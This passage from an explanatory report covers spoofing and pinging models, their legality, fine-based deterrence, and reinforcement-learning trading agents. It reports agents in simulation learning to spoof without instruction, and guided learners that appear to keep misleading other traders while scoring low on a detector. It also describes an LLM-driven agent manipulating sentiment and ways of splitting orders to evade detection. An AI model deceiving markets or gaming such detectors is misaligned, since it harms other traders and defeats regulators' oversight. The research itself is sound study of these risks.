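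Making the answers less reliable does discourage pinging. If a ping got an answer 60% of the time with a hidden order and 40% without one, an answer would raise the trader's estimated probability of a hidden order only from 0.3 to 0.39. The trader would still not buy ahead, so they would gain nothing from pinging, even if it were free.

A learning agent also has to estimate these probabilities. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* makes a similar point about trade-based manipulation, where estimation errors can severely undermine the opportunity to manipulate prices.

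### The pinging model

The pinging model has the same two grids, baseline costs and discount factor as the spoofing model, with pings in place of spoofs. The obstacle now represents a hidden order, and the trader cannot see which grid applies. The trader sees one of five observations, o1 to o5, which appear to correspond to the five combinations of contracts it can hold. A trader who observes o2, for example, has two As and one B but could be in s2, where a ping is profitable, or in s6, where it may cause a loss.

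When pings cost the same as honest orders, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that pinging was optimal for all five observations, and an honest order was equally good only in o2. When they raised the cost of every ping to 4.91, only honest actions were optimal. When they instead made pings shift the obstacle 50% or 10% of the time, pinging remained optimal for some observations. They concluded, as they had for spoofing, that higher costs deter pinging better than uncertainty does. This comparison is as uneven as the earlier one, and they never varied how uncertain the trader was about the hidden order's location.

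The baseline result probably overstates the case for pinging. In o4 the trader has one A and three Bs, and buying the last A reaches the goal on either grid and costs 1 with or without a ping. In o3 and o5 the trader can tell which grid it is on from its holdings, and an honest purchase ties for best in both states in the spoofing model's solution. Under the paper's stated costs, honest trading should therefore tie with pinging in at least three more observations than the paper reports.

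In o2 the belief matters. Extending the reconstruction of the spoofing model gives these values for an attempt to buy B at baseline costs:

| Action in o2 | If the state is s2 | If the state is s6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B with a ping | 16.10 | 14.30 |
| Buy B honestly | 15.30 | 16.10 |

Like a spoof, the ping clears the trader's path in s2 and blocks it in s6. It is the better choice only if the trader is at least 69% sure of being in s2. That threshold rises to 83% if a ping costs 2, and to 92% if it costs 4.

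If the charge is above 4.52, even a trader certain of being in s2 would choose the honest route. Doubt about the grid can therefore only reduce the charge needed, so it does not explain why the published figure of 4.91 is higher than the 4.53 for spoofing. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from how they solved the POMDP.

The o2 values also reveal a more basic problem. An honest order that runs into the obstacle carries no penalty and shows the trader which grid applies, whereas a failed ping carries a penalty of 1 and provides no better information. Pings in this model help the trader only by moving the obstacle, as spoofs do. The model therefore describes a spoofer with an incomplete view of the market better than it describes a trader searching for hidden orders.

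Newer POMDP models of trading emphasise inference more, although they concern ordinary trading. *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) includes the agent's belief about a hidden state in the Bellman equation. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), the agent sees the book but not the other traders' intentions or private information, and must mainly infer how well informed the traders behind incoming orders are. Such an agent could have a reason to ping, even if pinging is not defined as one of its actions, if it can place and cancel small orders and the market's response improves its predictions. A spoofer would exploit the same inference by feeding the agent misleading observations.

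### Is pinging illegal?

Scopino (2015), in *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed “Pinging” and “Front Running”*, argues that pinging in American futures markets probably breaks the law when traders send orders and immediately cancel them, though merely watching other people's orders does not. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues cite this article on the controversy over pinging. Scopino worked for the CFTC but wrote in a personal capacity.

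One of his grounds was the ban on spoofing, which also covers conduct "of the character of" spoofing. He argued that firms that cancel 70–95% of their orders cannot credibly deny intending to cancel them. He thought the CFTC's general rule against manipulative and deceptive devices was an even stronger ground, because pings act as decoys that lead large traders to reveal themselves.

It is hard to argue that pinging is spoofing, because a pinger may be happy for the order to trade, since a fill reveals a hidden order. Such a trader intends to cancel only if nobody takes the order. In its 2013 guidance, the CFTC exempted cancellations that are part of a good-faith attempt to complete a trade, and its four examples of spoofing do not mention pinging. But it did not adopt a proposal to exempt every order that runs the risk of being filled.

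Scopino acknowledged that the spoofing ban, read this broadly, arguably covers almost all high-frequency trading. He also asked how anyone could tell true orders from false ones when most traders are programs that hold positions for fractions of a second. *The Clayton Rule on Speed*, a critical column in FOW, cites his article as an example of how far regulators might go in criminalising high-speed strategies.

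American enforcement shows that wanting information is not a defence. The CFTC (2011) fined Bunge Global Markets $550,000 because two of its traders had entered soybean futures orders before the market opened, only to find out how much support there was at particular prices. The CFTC (2018) fined Mizuho Bank $250,000 because a trader had placed and cancelled large orders to test the market's reaction. Neither case settles the legal status of ordinary pinging. Bunge's traders cancelled their orders before anyone could fill them, and the orders distorted the published estimate of the opening price. Mizuho's orders were large, whereas a ping is a small order that others can fill immediately.

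Exchange rules are stricter before trading opens. According to Eventus' *Keeping an eye on the open*, the exchange operator CME Group prohibits traders from scanning the book for hidden orders during this period. The Chicago Board of Trade, one of its exchanges, fined a trader $10,000 and suspended him for 25 business days because he had entered orders before the open, partly to gauge the depth of the book. The commentator Bob Zwirb thought this purpose seemed benign.

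The EU's entry on ping orders, published on EUR-Lex, specifically mentions dark platforms. The entry is only an indicator of manipulation and does not by itself prove it.

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), considers how the trader intends to use the information. In its 2026 *Guidance on Certain Manipulative and Deceptive Trading Practices*, CIRO warns that pinging may be manipulative if the aim is to detect a large buyer or seller and trade "ahead of, rather than with" them. That would cover the trader in the invented example, but not an investor who pings to find someone to trade with. Honest investors also learn about hidden liquidity from their own orders. *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (2012), for instance, presents an algorithm that learns how to divide a large trade among dark pools.

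### Why charge for pings instead of fining them?

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues interpreted the 4.91 as a higher transaction cost because they regarded pinging as legal. The interpretation makes no difference in the model, where a fee and a fine reduce the reward by the same amount. In a real market, however, the exchange can collect a fee every time without proving intent.

But the exchange would have to know which orders are pings, because the model applies the higher cost only to them. A fee on all completed trades would encourage pinging in s2, where the honest route takes four trades and the pinging route only two. A fee on cancelled orders would be better targeted, although it would also fall on market makers who cancel orders to update their prices.

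Traders could also avoid the fee by not pinging. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues point out that high-frequency traders could infer hidden orders from the flow of visible ones, a practice Scopino considers lawful. In the invented example, with pings at $1, a trader whose belief rose above 0.78 through such inference would buy ahead of the investor without pinging.

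## Weighing profit against an expected fine in a model fitted to Nasdaq data

In the grid model, a charge stopped spoofing once it exceeded the gain over honest trading, but that gain was invented, so the threshold of 4.52 had no meaning in dollars. The standard account of such calculations is the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) used Nasdaq data to estimate how other traders respond to the order book. In its simulations, spoofing earned a seller of 9,000 Intel shares an extra $3,639 in five minutes, and a charge of $12 per second of spoofing stopped it. The charge is consistent with the estimated rates, but the profit looks too high, and nearly all of it depends on false orders misleading other traders continuously for five minutes.

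### Becker's offender

Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the best alternative use of the same time and resources. If the offence brings an income Y, and with probability p leads to a conviction that costs the offender f, its expected utility is

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

U measures how much the offender values each amount of money. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, expected utility reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected fine. Doubling the fine then deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction.

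Other offenders respond differently. Suppose a spoof earns $1,000 more than honest trading and carries an expected fine of $900, either a 10% chance of paying $9,000 or a 1% chance of paying $90,000. The table shows what the spoof is worth to three hypothetical traders.

| Trader | 10% chance of $9,000 | 1% chance of $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $100 | $100 |
| Risk-averse, with $100,000 (logarithmic utility) | $62 | −$1,215 |
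| Risk-neutral, trading through a company with $20,000 | $100 | $790 |

The rare, large fine deters the risk-averse trader, who would lose almost everything if fined, but it does not deter the trader with limited liability, who can pay at most $21,000, including the gain, and so faces an expected cost of only $210. No fine would deter this second trader unless the chance of paying it were at least 4.8%.

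This matters because high fines cost society less than frequent convictions. Police and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them heavily. He also noted the common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and inferred from it that offenders tend to like risk. Limited liability would also make severity less effective, since raising a fine doesn't further deter someone who cannot pay the current one.

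Fines for spoofing are sometimes small relative to the gain. Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm* describes a 2025 settlement in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission made a day trader give up $234,803, with interest, and pay a penalty of $70,441. If those were the only consequences, and the first sum was the whole gain, a risk-neutral trader would find spoofing worthwhile unless they thought the chance of being caught was at least 77%.

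### A seller who can tilt the book

The trader in Cartea and colleagues' model has shares to sell, in equal lots, before a deadline. The model summarises the order book by the imbalance at the best bid and best ask, the measure Gould and Bonart used. The book is buy-heavy when the imbalance is above 1/3, meaning the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best ask. It is sell-heavy below −1/3 and neutral in between.

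The book switches among these three regimes as a continuous-time Markov chain, so the chance of a switch in the next instant depends only on the current regime. Each regime has its own rates for incoming market orders and for one-cent moves in the mid-price. The table gives the estimates for Intel in more readable units, with the first two rows calculated from the estimated switching rates.

| | Buy-heavy | Neutral | Sell-heavy |
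|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a spell | 1.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Share of the time | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| Market orders to buy, per minute | 16.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Price rises per minute | 11.9 | 49.2 | 5.8 |
| Price falls per minute | 5.8 | 49.2 | 11.9 |

The seller always keeps a genuine limit order at the best ask and makes two decisions at each moment. The first is whether to sell one lot immediately with a market order, which brings 0.8 cents a share below the mid-price after fees, whereas a sale by limit order brings 0.7 cents above it. The second is whether to keep enough false buy orders at the best bid to make the book buy-heavy. While those orders are there, buyers arrive and prices move at the buy-heavy rates, just as they would if the orders were genuine.

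The false orders carry some risk because a fill leaves the seller with two more lots to sell. Market orders to sell arrive 2.4 times a minute in a buy-heavy book, and each has a 50% chance of filling two lots of the false orders if the book would otherwise be neutral, or 60% if it would otherwise be sell-heavy.

The seller chooses these actions to maximise the expected value of

final cash + value of unsold shares − φ_q ∫ Q² dt − φ_f ∫ c dt.

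Q is the number of lots held. The first integral is an inventory penalty, which grows with the square of the holding and represents the seller's reluctance to hold shares. In the second integral, c equals 1 while the false orders are in the book and 0 otherwise, so φ_f is a charge for each second of spoofing. Cartea and colleagues describe it as the fine that authorities impose if they detect the manipulation.

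The solution comes from a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation. Rearranged, its rule for a seller who is not about to use a market order is to spoof whenever

σq(D₁ − D_Z) + p_sell(λ₁ − λ_Z)A + p_buy λ⁻ B > φ_f.

The three terms on the left are what the false orders earn per second:

- The first is the better price trend on the q lots still held. D_Z is the rate of price rises minus the rate of price falls in the current regime Z, D₁ is the same difference in a buy-heavy book, and σ is the size of a tick.
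- The second is the value of faster sales. Market orders to buy arrive at rate λ₁ instead of λ_Z, each fills the seller's limit order with probability p_sell, and A is the gain when one does.
- The third is the gain or loss from accidental purchases. Market orders to sell arrive at rate λ⁻, each fills false orders with probability p_buy, and B is what the extra lots are worth to the seller.

Only the first term grows directly with the number of lots, so spoofing is most attractive to a seller with many lots left. At a low charge, the optimal policy is to spoof neutral and sell-heavy books until few shares are left. The seller never spoofs a book that is already buy-heavy.

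### Selling 9,000 shares of Intel

Cartea and colleagues estimated the rates from Nasdaq orders in October 2017, leaving out the first and last half hour of each trading day. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a seller with 300 seconds to sell 30 lots. The results below are for lots of 300 shares, roughly the size of an average limit order in Intel.

| Charge per second of spoofing | Lots sold by limit order | Lots sold by market order | Lots bought by accident | Average gain over honest selling |
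|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | – |
| $12.00 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |
| $8.10 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $2,121 |
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $3,639 |

The gains are calculated before subtracting the charge. Without a charge, the spoofer earns $12.13 more than the honest seller for every 30 shares, or about 40 cents a share, in a stock with a spread of one cent. The standard deviation of the proceeds rises from $168 to $815, which is unlikely to deter even a fairly cautious seller when the average gain is so much larger. In a separate run with a much smaller inventory penalty, spoofing without a charge left the mid-price 52 cents higher after five minutes than it would otherwise have been.

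A charge of $8.10 a second reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it. Judging by the accidental purchases, the false orders stay in the book a little under half as long as they do when there is no charge. At $12 a second, the seller behaves exactly like the honest seller.

### Almost all the profit comes from the price trend

Cartea and colleagues attribute the extra profit to the rising price and to better execution, since the spoofer sells more by limit order and earns the spread on accidental purchases. They do not say how much each contributes, but based on the table and the fees, better execution accounts for about $80 of the $3,639. The other 98% comes from holding shares while the price rises.

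The size of that rise is hard to reconcile with the estimated rates. In a permanently buy-heavy book, the price gains 6.1 cents a minute on average, or 31 cents in five minutes rather than 52. The reported profit is consistent with the 52-cent rise. If the free spoofer's holdings fall steadily from 30 lots to the 15 that remain for market orders, the average holding is about 6,800 shares, and a 52-cent rise earns around $3,550 on them. With a 31-cent rise, the total gain would be about $2,170. Cartea and colleagues do not explain the difference.

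The charge that stops spoofing, however, fits the smaller rise. For a seller with all 9,000 shares and a neutral book, the buy-heavy price trend is worth $9.22 a second, and faster sales add about 30 cents. This total falls between the $8.10 charge, at which the simulated seller still spoofs, and the $12 charge, at which it stops. If the price really rose by 52 cents in five minutes, the trend alone would be worth $15.70 a second, and the seller would still spoof at $12. Most likely, the researchers calculated the seller's policy from the published rates but simulated prices that rose faster. In that case, the threshold of roughly $9.50 a second is more trustworthy than the profit.

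In a sell-heavy book, the fine does not have to outweigh the benefit of avoiding a fall in price, because an honest seller can avoid the fall by selling immediately with market orders. Counting that benefit would make false orders seem worth twice as much, since they turn a falling price into a rising one.

The threshold also depends on the size of the sale. For 90,000 shares in lots of 3,000, every amount in the model is ten times as large, including the charge needed to deter spoofing. A fixed penalty that deters a small seller may therefore do little to deter a large one.

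### From a charge per second to a fine

The spoofer is never caught in the model, but pays a charge, φ_f, for every second that false orders are in the book. For a risk-neutral seller, this is equivalent to a fine multiplied by the chance of incurring it in each second. A seller who spoofs whenever the book is not already buy-heavy has false orders in it for about 227 of the 300 seconds. At $12 a second, that costs about $2,700 per sale.

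| Chance that one such sale leads to a fine | Fine with the same expected cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | $27,000 |
| 1% | $270,000 |
| 0.01% | $27 million |

Becker's other two offenders would not treat these rows as equivalent. A risk-averse trader would fear the last row far more than the first. A company that could pay only $1 million would face an expected cost of less than $2,700 if the chance of a fine were below 0.27%.

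The constant charge also assumes that every second of spoofing is equally likely to attract attention. Making a neutral Intel book buy-heavy takes about 3,250 false shares on average, and making a sell-heavy book buy-heavy takes about 10,150, but the charge is the same. Larger orders would presumably be easier to detect, as would a pattern that lasts for minutes rather than a second. A spoofer would then probably use short bursts early in the sale, when it has the most shares left to sell. A fine calculated for continuous spoofing might not deter those bursts, because they earn the most per second and carry the least risk.

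The seller also knows φ_f exactly. Becker's theory does not require this, since an offender acts on the penalty he expects, even if he is wrong. So how well a fine deters spoofing depends on traders' estimates of it. If the true expected charge is $12 a second and the threshold is $9.50, a seller who underestimates the charge by more than about a fifth will spoof. A trader who has spoofed for years without hearing from a regulator could easily underestimate it by more than that.

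### Would other traders go on believing the book?

Almost all the profit comes from the price trend, so the most important assumption is that other traders respond to a false imbalance exactly as they respond to a genuine one, for as long as it lasts. There are two reasons to doubt this assumption.

The first is duration. In the Intel data, a buy-heavy spell lasts 1.2 seconds on average, but the model applies the rate at which prices rise during those spells for five minutes without a break. Traders who had already bought or raised their prices in response to the imbalance would have less reason to do so again. Liu's poster on spoofing in cryptocurrency markets describes the effects of spoofing orders as dissipating quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise.

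The second is that the rates are correlations. When honest buy orders dominate the book, the price may rise partly because the traders who placed them know something, or give up waiting and buy at the ask. A spoofer's orders can imitate demand, but the spoofer will not make those later purchases. The effect of a false imbalance is therefore probably smaller than the data suggest, and so is the fine needed to deter it. If false orders attracted buyers without moving the price, the gain would be about $80 per sale, and a charge of around 35 cents a second would cancel it.

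Intel also suits a spoofer better than some other stocks. For Amazon, Google and Baidu, market orders to buy arrived more often when the book was sell-heavy than when it was buy-heavy, the reverse of what a spoofer needs. The price still tended to follow the imbalance for Amazon and Baidu, but hardly did for Google. Gould and Bonart likewise found that imbalance was less predictive for expensive stocks. Cartea and colleagues solved the trading problem only for Intel, so their thresholds are a poor guide to the fine needed to deter spoofing in a stock like Google.

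Another of the model's simplifications works in the opposite direction. The model places false orders at the best bid, where Fabre and Challet warn that a large trade could fill them. In the Intel example, such a trade could leave the seller with 10,000 unwanted shares, but the model never fills more than 600 at a time. This omitted risk would make spoofing at the best bid less attractive. However, Fabre and Challet also cite earlier work in which orders further from the best price did not necessarily influence it less. If so, a spoofer could get a similar effect at less risk by placing the orders deeper in the book. Cartea and colleagues' seller cannot do this, and deterring it would take a higher fine.

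### When the market maker expects spoofing

In *Spoofing in Equilibrium*, Williams and Skrzypacz (2021) drop the assumption that other traders are naive. In their much simpler market, a spoofer who wants to buy places a sell order, cancels it, and then buys. The market maker knows that some traders do this, but the same sequence could come from an honest seller who cancelled for a good reason, followed by an unrelated buyer. The market maker therefore lowers the price a little after a cancelled sell order, so the spoofer still buys at a discount.

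The discount shrinks as spoofing becomes more common, because a cancelled order is then less likely to be sincere. If a is the share of traders who know the asset's true value and m is the share who spoof, the gain from spoofing is

G = a · h / (m + h),

where h depends mainly on how often honest traders cancel. Traders take up spoofing until G has fallen to the expected penalty. The table shows the result for one set of invented values (a = 0.5, h = 0.1575), in a market where 30% of traders are able to spoof.

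| Expected penalty | Share of traders who spoof |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 4% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

Scepticism alone makes spoofing less profitable in this model but does not end it. With no penalty, all 30% spoof and each gains 0.17, whereas the first spoofer in an honest market would gain 0.5.

As a rising penalty drives spoofers out, the market maker trusts cancelled orders more, and spoofing becomes more profitable for those who remain. To stop the last of them, the expected penalty has to match the gain available in a market where everyone trusts the order book. Cartea and colleagues assume this trust, which may overstate what spoofing earns where it is common, but it is the right assumption for calculating the fine that would eliminate spoofing.

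## A profit-maximising trader in a simulated exchange learns to spoof

The traders in the models above either had spoofing on their list of actions or knew in advance how the market would respond to false orders. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd gave a learning agent neither advantage. It could buy, sell, bid and cancel, and its only goal was profit. After ten simulated trading days, it had a policy that closely resembled a known spoofing strategy and earned more than a hundred times as much as honest trading. Byrd then built a spoofing detector into the training, which cut the agent's average detector score by more than 90%. But traders who relied on the order book still lost about 47 times as much as they did alongside a learner that could not spoof, so it is doubtful that the agent had stopped misleading them.

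### Six actions and seven facts

The experiment ran in ABIDES, an agent-based simulation with a limit order book. Byrd filled the market with 500 "zero-intelligence" traders, which send orders at random prices around a private valuation of the share, and 500 value traders, which trade when the market price differs from their own valuation. Another ten traders predict short-term price moves from order-book imbalance. The experimental trader is much faster than these ten. Its messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs take at least 21 microseconds.

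The learner uses Q-learning with a table. Its state consists of seven true-or-false facts:

- whether it holds shares
- whether it bought them at a good price
- whether buying now would be cheap
- whether selling now would meet its profit target
- whether selling now would exceed its maximum loss
- whether it has unfilled orders
- whether the market has moved since it placed them

| Action | Effect |
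|---|---|
| Aggressive entry | Buys a set quantity at the best price available |
| Passive entry | Places a bid slightly below the current price |
| Exit | Sells all the shares held |
| Cancel | Cancels all unfilled orders |
| Update | Cancels the bids and places new ones near the current price |
| Do nothing | Waits |

The reward is the dollar gain or loss on each completed sale, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange.

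None of these actions is spoofing on its own, and passive entry is an ordinary way to buy. Passive entry becomes part of a spoof when the agent already holds the shares it wants to sell. The agent buys, places a large bid it does not need, refreshes the bid as the price rises, sells at the higher price and cancels the bid.

### What the learner earned

Byrd trained each learner in ten separate runs of ten market days, then tested it for another ten days per run. He compared the learners with two fixed rules, one honest and one written to spoof. The detector score runs from 0 to 1, and all profits are daily averages.

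| Trader | Profit | Detector score | Result for each of the nine slower imbalance traders | Result for the fastest imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 | $1,985 |
| Restricted learner | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 | $2,123 |
| Spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 | −$14,827 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 | −$214,718 |
| Learner guided by action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 | −$12,070 |
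| Learner guided by reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 | −$10,882 |

The table shows the unrestricted learner's profit with bids of 2,500 shares. It earned $120,997 with bids of 1,500 shares and $23,644 with bids of 750. The learner also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to other traders filling its false orders.

When the learner was unrestricted, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $7 million a day. The learner received less than 1% of that, and the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the order book. Multiplying each group's average profit by its number of traders gives totals that add up to almost exactly zero, as they should in a closed market.

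Byrd attributes this gain to the imbalance traders no longer being able to exploit the traders who gained. That explains only a tiny part of it, because nine of the ten imbalance traders were already losing money in the honest market. More likely, false signals led the imbalance traders to buy too high and sell too low, and their counterparties profited.

These ten traders never adapt, however much they lose, so the dollar figures show which policy the reward favoured in this market but not how much spoofing would earn in a real one.

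### A detector trained on one spoofer

A table of Q-values contains no intent, so Byrd defined spoofing by a high score from a detector. To train the detector, he put a hand-written spoofer into the simulated market and recorded every trader's orders and cancellations in blocks of 20. A neural network then learned to tell the spoofer's blocks, about 3% of the 2.6 million, from all the others. The final network made only 37 mistakes on the 20% of the data that Byrd had set aside for testing.

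The network did so using only the type of each action (order or cancellation) and its side (buy or sell), without the price or size of any order. A similar network given only the sequence of orders and cancellations still caught 99.9% of the spoofer's blocks, and about 3% of its alarms were false.

These results suggest the task was too easy. The simulated market had no market makers, who place and cancel orders all day for legitimate reasons. The detector learned to distinguish one program from a few very different ones, and might well flag an honest market maker.

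The evidence that the unrestricted learner spoofed is still fairly strong. It scored nearly as high as the rule written to spoof, while honest traders scored zero. Its profits and the imbalance traders' losses also point to spoofing, and neither depends on the detector. A low score is weaker evidence of honesty, especially for an agent whose training rewards low scores.

### Two ways to use the detector

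Byrd's first form of guidance, reward shaping, reduces the reward for each profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

Θ is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. At a score of 0.9, a $100 profit counts as $10 in training, but losses count in full. For the earlier seller of 200 shares, the spoof was worth $1.90 and the honest order $1.52. A score of just over 0.11 on each successful spoof would make the honest order the better choice.

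Reward shaping is often meant only to speed up learning. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) adds the change in the value of a market maker's holdings to its reward at every step. These additions cancel out over the whole trading period, so they don't change the optimal policy. Byrd's multiplication, which does not cancel out, is meant to make a different policy optimal.

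The second form, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses actions. Byrd's agent normally picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's entry in the table. Reranking adds each candidate action to the recent history, runs the detector on the result to get a score Θ, and replaces Q with Q × (1 − Θ).

Suppose the agent can place a passive bid, valued at 3, or wait, valued at 2. It would normally choose the bid 73% of the time. If the bid would raise the detector score to 0.9 and waiting would leave it at zero, it would choose the bid 15% of the time.

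When values are negative, the formula makes the guidance encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. If the bid is worth −2 and waiting is worth 0, the agent would normally bid 12% of the time. At a score of 0.9, the bid's value becomes −0.2, and the agent bids 45% of the time.

Reranking also doesn't change the rewards, so the agent's table can still show spoofing as profitable. If an operator switched the detector off after training, the agent might spoof again. Reward shaping, by contrast, lowers the values in the table itself.

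### How this differs from a fine

Reward shaping resembles a fine that takes a share of the profit immediately, at nearly every sale that follows a recognisable spoof. At a score of 0.9, it takes $90 of a $100 profit. A fine imposed 1% of the time would have to be $9,000 to have the same expected cost.

Real penalties are also much slower. In June 2026 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), filed settled charges against a day trader, Mingran Wang, for spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024. The charges came 19 months after the alleged scheme ended and more than four and a half years after it began, and the court had not yet set any civil penalty. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the alleged scheme involved more than 3,000 spoofs and brought in about $1.3 million, or roughly $430 per spoof. An agent that learned from its rewards over ten days would have received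 thousands of small gains and no fine.

Taking a share of the profit has an advantage over a fixed fine because the penalty grows with the size of the trade. But it can't turn a profitable sale into a loss, so it works only if the agent has a better alternative. Based on the averages in the table, a score of 0.755 would leave the unrestricted learner with about $15,100 a day in counted profit, still 29 times what the honest rule earned. The shaped learner found a third policy that earned almost $20,000 with a low score.

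The biggest difference is that nobody pays the penalty. It exists only in the agent's training, so the firm would still keep the full profit from any spoofing. In this market, the guided learner makes about $40,000 a day less than the unrestricted one. Unless the law required such controls, a firm that cared only about profit would accept the lower profit only if it expected larger fines without the guidance.

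### Did the guided learners stop spoofing?

Byrd concluded that the agents had learned to make a good profit without spoofing. Their rare catastrophic losses disappeared, and the other traders' results became much less volatile. Action reranking did slightly better than reward shaping on both profit and detector score.

The imbalance traders' losses, by contrast, suggest that a guided learner spoofs with about half the effect of the rule written to spoof. The fastest imbalance trader made about $2,000 a day in the honest markets. Alongside the guided learners it lost $11,000 to $12,000 a day, close to its $14,827 loss to the spoofing rule. All ten together lost a little over half as much as they did to that rule.

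Most of the reranked learner's profit must come from behaviour that the detector does not flag. Its score is about one-eighteenth of the unrestricted learner's. If it had spoofed in the way the detector recognises, but one-eighteenth as often, it would have made around $3,500 a day from spoofing, but its profit was nearly $22,000.

The behaviour could be honest. Large bids from a trader who really wants to buy also mislead anyone who reads too much into the imbalance, and the guided learners could place such bids while the restricted learner could not. The behaviour could also be spoofing with the steps in an unfamiliar order. Byrd doesn't report how many of the bids traded or how often the agent sold while its own bids were waiting, which one would need to know to tell the two apart. He acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several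 detectors together.

A spoofer can also hide by splitting up the sequence of orders. Wang allegedly placed his false orders through one broker and his real trades through another, so neither broker's records would have shown the whole pattern. *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (2024), by Byrd's student Warlick, considers learning agents that share information but reach the exchange through separate connections. A detector would have to check every combination of connections that might belong together, and there would soon be too many to check. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which Byrd co-wrote, proposes one detector beside each trading model and another that reads the whole firm's orders. The firm-wide detector could catch agents that spoof together inside one firm, but would miss a trader who splits orders between two firms.

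### How much the action set gave away

Seven true-or-false facts allow at most 128 states, so with six actions the learner had at most 768 values to estimate. An agent choosing among those actions at random has a 1 in 1,296 chance of buying, bidding, selling and cancelling in that order. If it could choose among 100 orders with various prices and sizes, there would be 100 million sequences of four orders, although many would be variants of the same spoof.

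Byrd also made some of the spoofer's decisions himself. He fixed the size and depth of the passive bids, so the agent never had to discover that false orders should be large and placed away from the best price. A single action cancelled everything, and one of the seven facts showed when the price had risen enough to sell. Before training any learner, Byrd checked that a rule written with the same facts and actions could spoof profitably. This was a sensible test, but it meant the learner was searching a small set of strategies known to contain a very profitable spoof.

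The agent still had to find the right sequence from rewards alone. With five of the six bid sizes, it earned more than the average for Byrd's rule.

The evidence that removing cancellation prevents spoofing comes from the restricted learner, which had also lost passive entry and updating. It could only buy at once, sell or wait, so it could not place a false bid. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of cancellation, although Byrd (2025), in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams*, later summarised the result by saying that a Q-learning agent will learn to spoof if it is allowed to cancel orders.

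The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of cancellation. It lacks a comparison with a learning agent that can place bids but never withdraw them. That agent's bids could still push the price up, but they might also be filled, leaving it with shares it did not want. Being unable to cancel would probably discourage spoofing, though it would also make passive trading riskier for honest traders.

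### Later experiments

Agents can learn some kinds of manipulation without being limited to a short menu of actions. The agent that found profitable round trips in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* could choose any quantity to buy or sell, up to a limit, at each of 21 steps. It succeeded at moderate volatility, but at high volatility both it and a conventional model failed. However, it chose only one number at each step, whereas a spoofer has to coordinate orders on both sides of the book.

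Warlick's study is the closest thing to a replication. He replaced the table with a neural network that can take in exact prices, and trained it in ABIDES for 45 days. The network also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick does not give the frequency of either outcome in his one-page summary. He thought the network might be better at inferring hidden patterns in the market, which would give it ways to profit without spoofing that Byrd's learner lacked.

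Work from the same group has extended the experiment to other kinds of misconduct. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learner control over the tone of social media posts written by a language model. Another simulated trader read the posts and traded on their mood. The learner increased its profit by manipulating the tone, again without any instruction to deceive. As in the spoofing experiment, the designer had provided both a way to mislead others and a trader that would be misled.

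A learning agent does not always exploit an opportunity to misbehave. In *Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets*, Dasgupta tested whether a broker's learning agent would trade ahead of its clients if it could see their waiting orders. Agents with and without access to the orders had indistinguishable results. The agent with access did sometimes trade just before a client, but Dasgupta could not rule out coincidence.

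These follow-ups all come from Byrd or students he supervised, so they are not independent confirmation. His newer simulator replays real Nasdaq orders and lets simulated traders trade against them. In his tests, the simple imbalance traders that a spoofer exploits lost money on average even with no spoofer present. Traders this naive may not last long in a real market, but the 2022 learner depended on ten of them that never stopped trading.

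## What other learning algorithms discover

Byrd chose the size and depth of his learner's false bids, so it only had to learn when to use them. Other researchers gave their algorithms different help. In the study closest to Byrd's, a market maker can place both ordinary and large orders, and its best policy includes spoofing if it tolerates enough risk. The other studies concern trade-based manipulation and show that learning algorithms can exploit how prices respond to trades, but not that the algorithms would use false orders.

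### A market maker that can place large orders

In 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when a market maker's algorithm would learn to spoof. Cartea had also worked on the 2020 model of a seller of Intel shares, but that seller had spoofing as an explicit choice. The market maker does not. At each step it can bid for one unit or offer one for sale at the best price, buy or sell one unit with a market order, place a large bid or a large offer, or wait. Limit orders expire before the next step. Its state consists of its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy, and its reward is

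change in wealth − αq²

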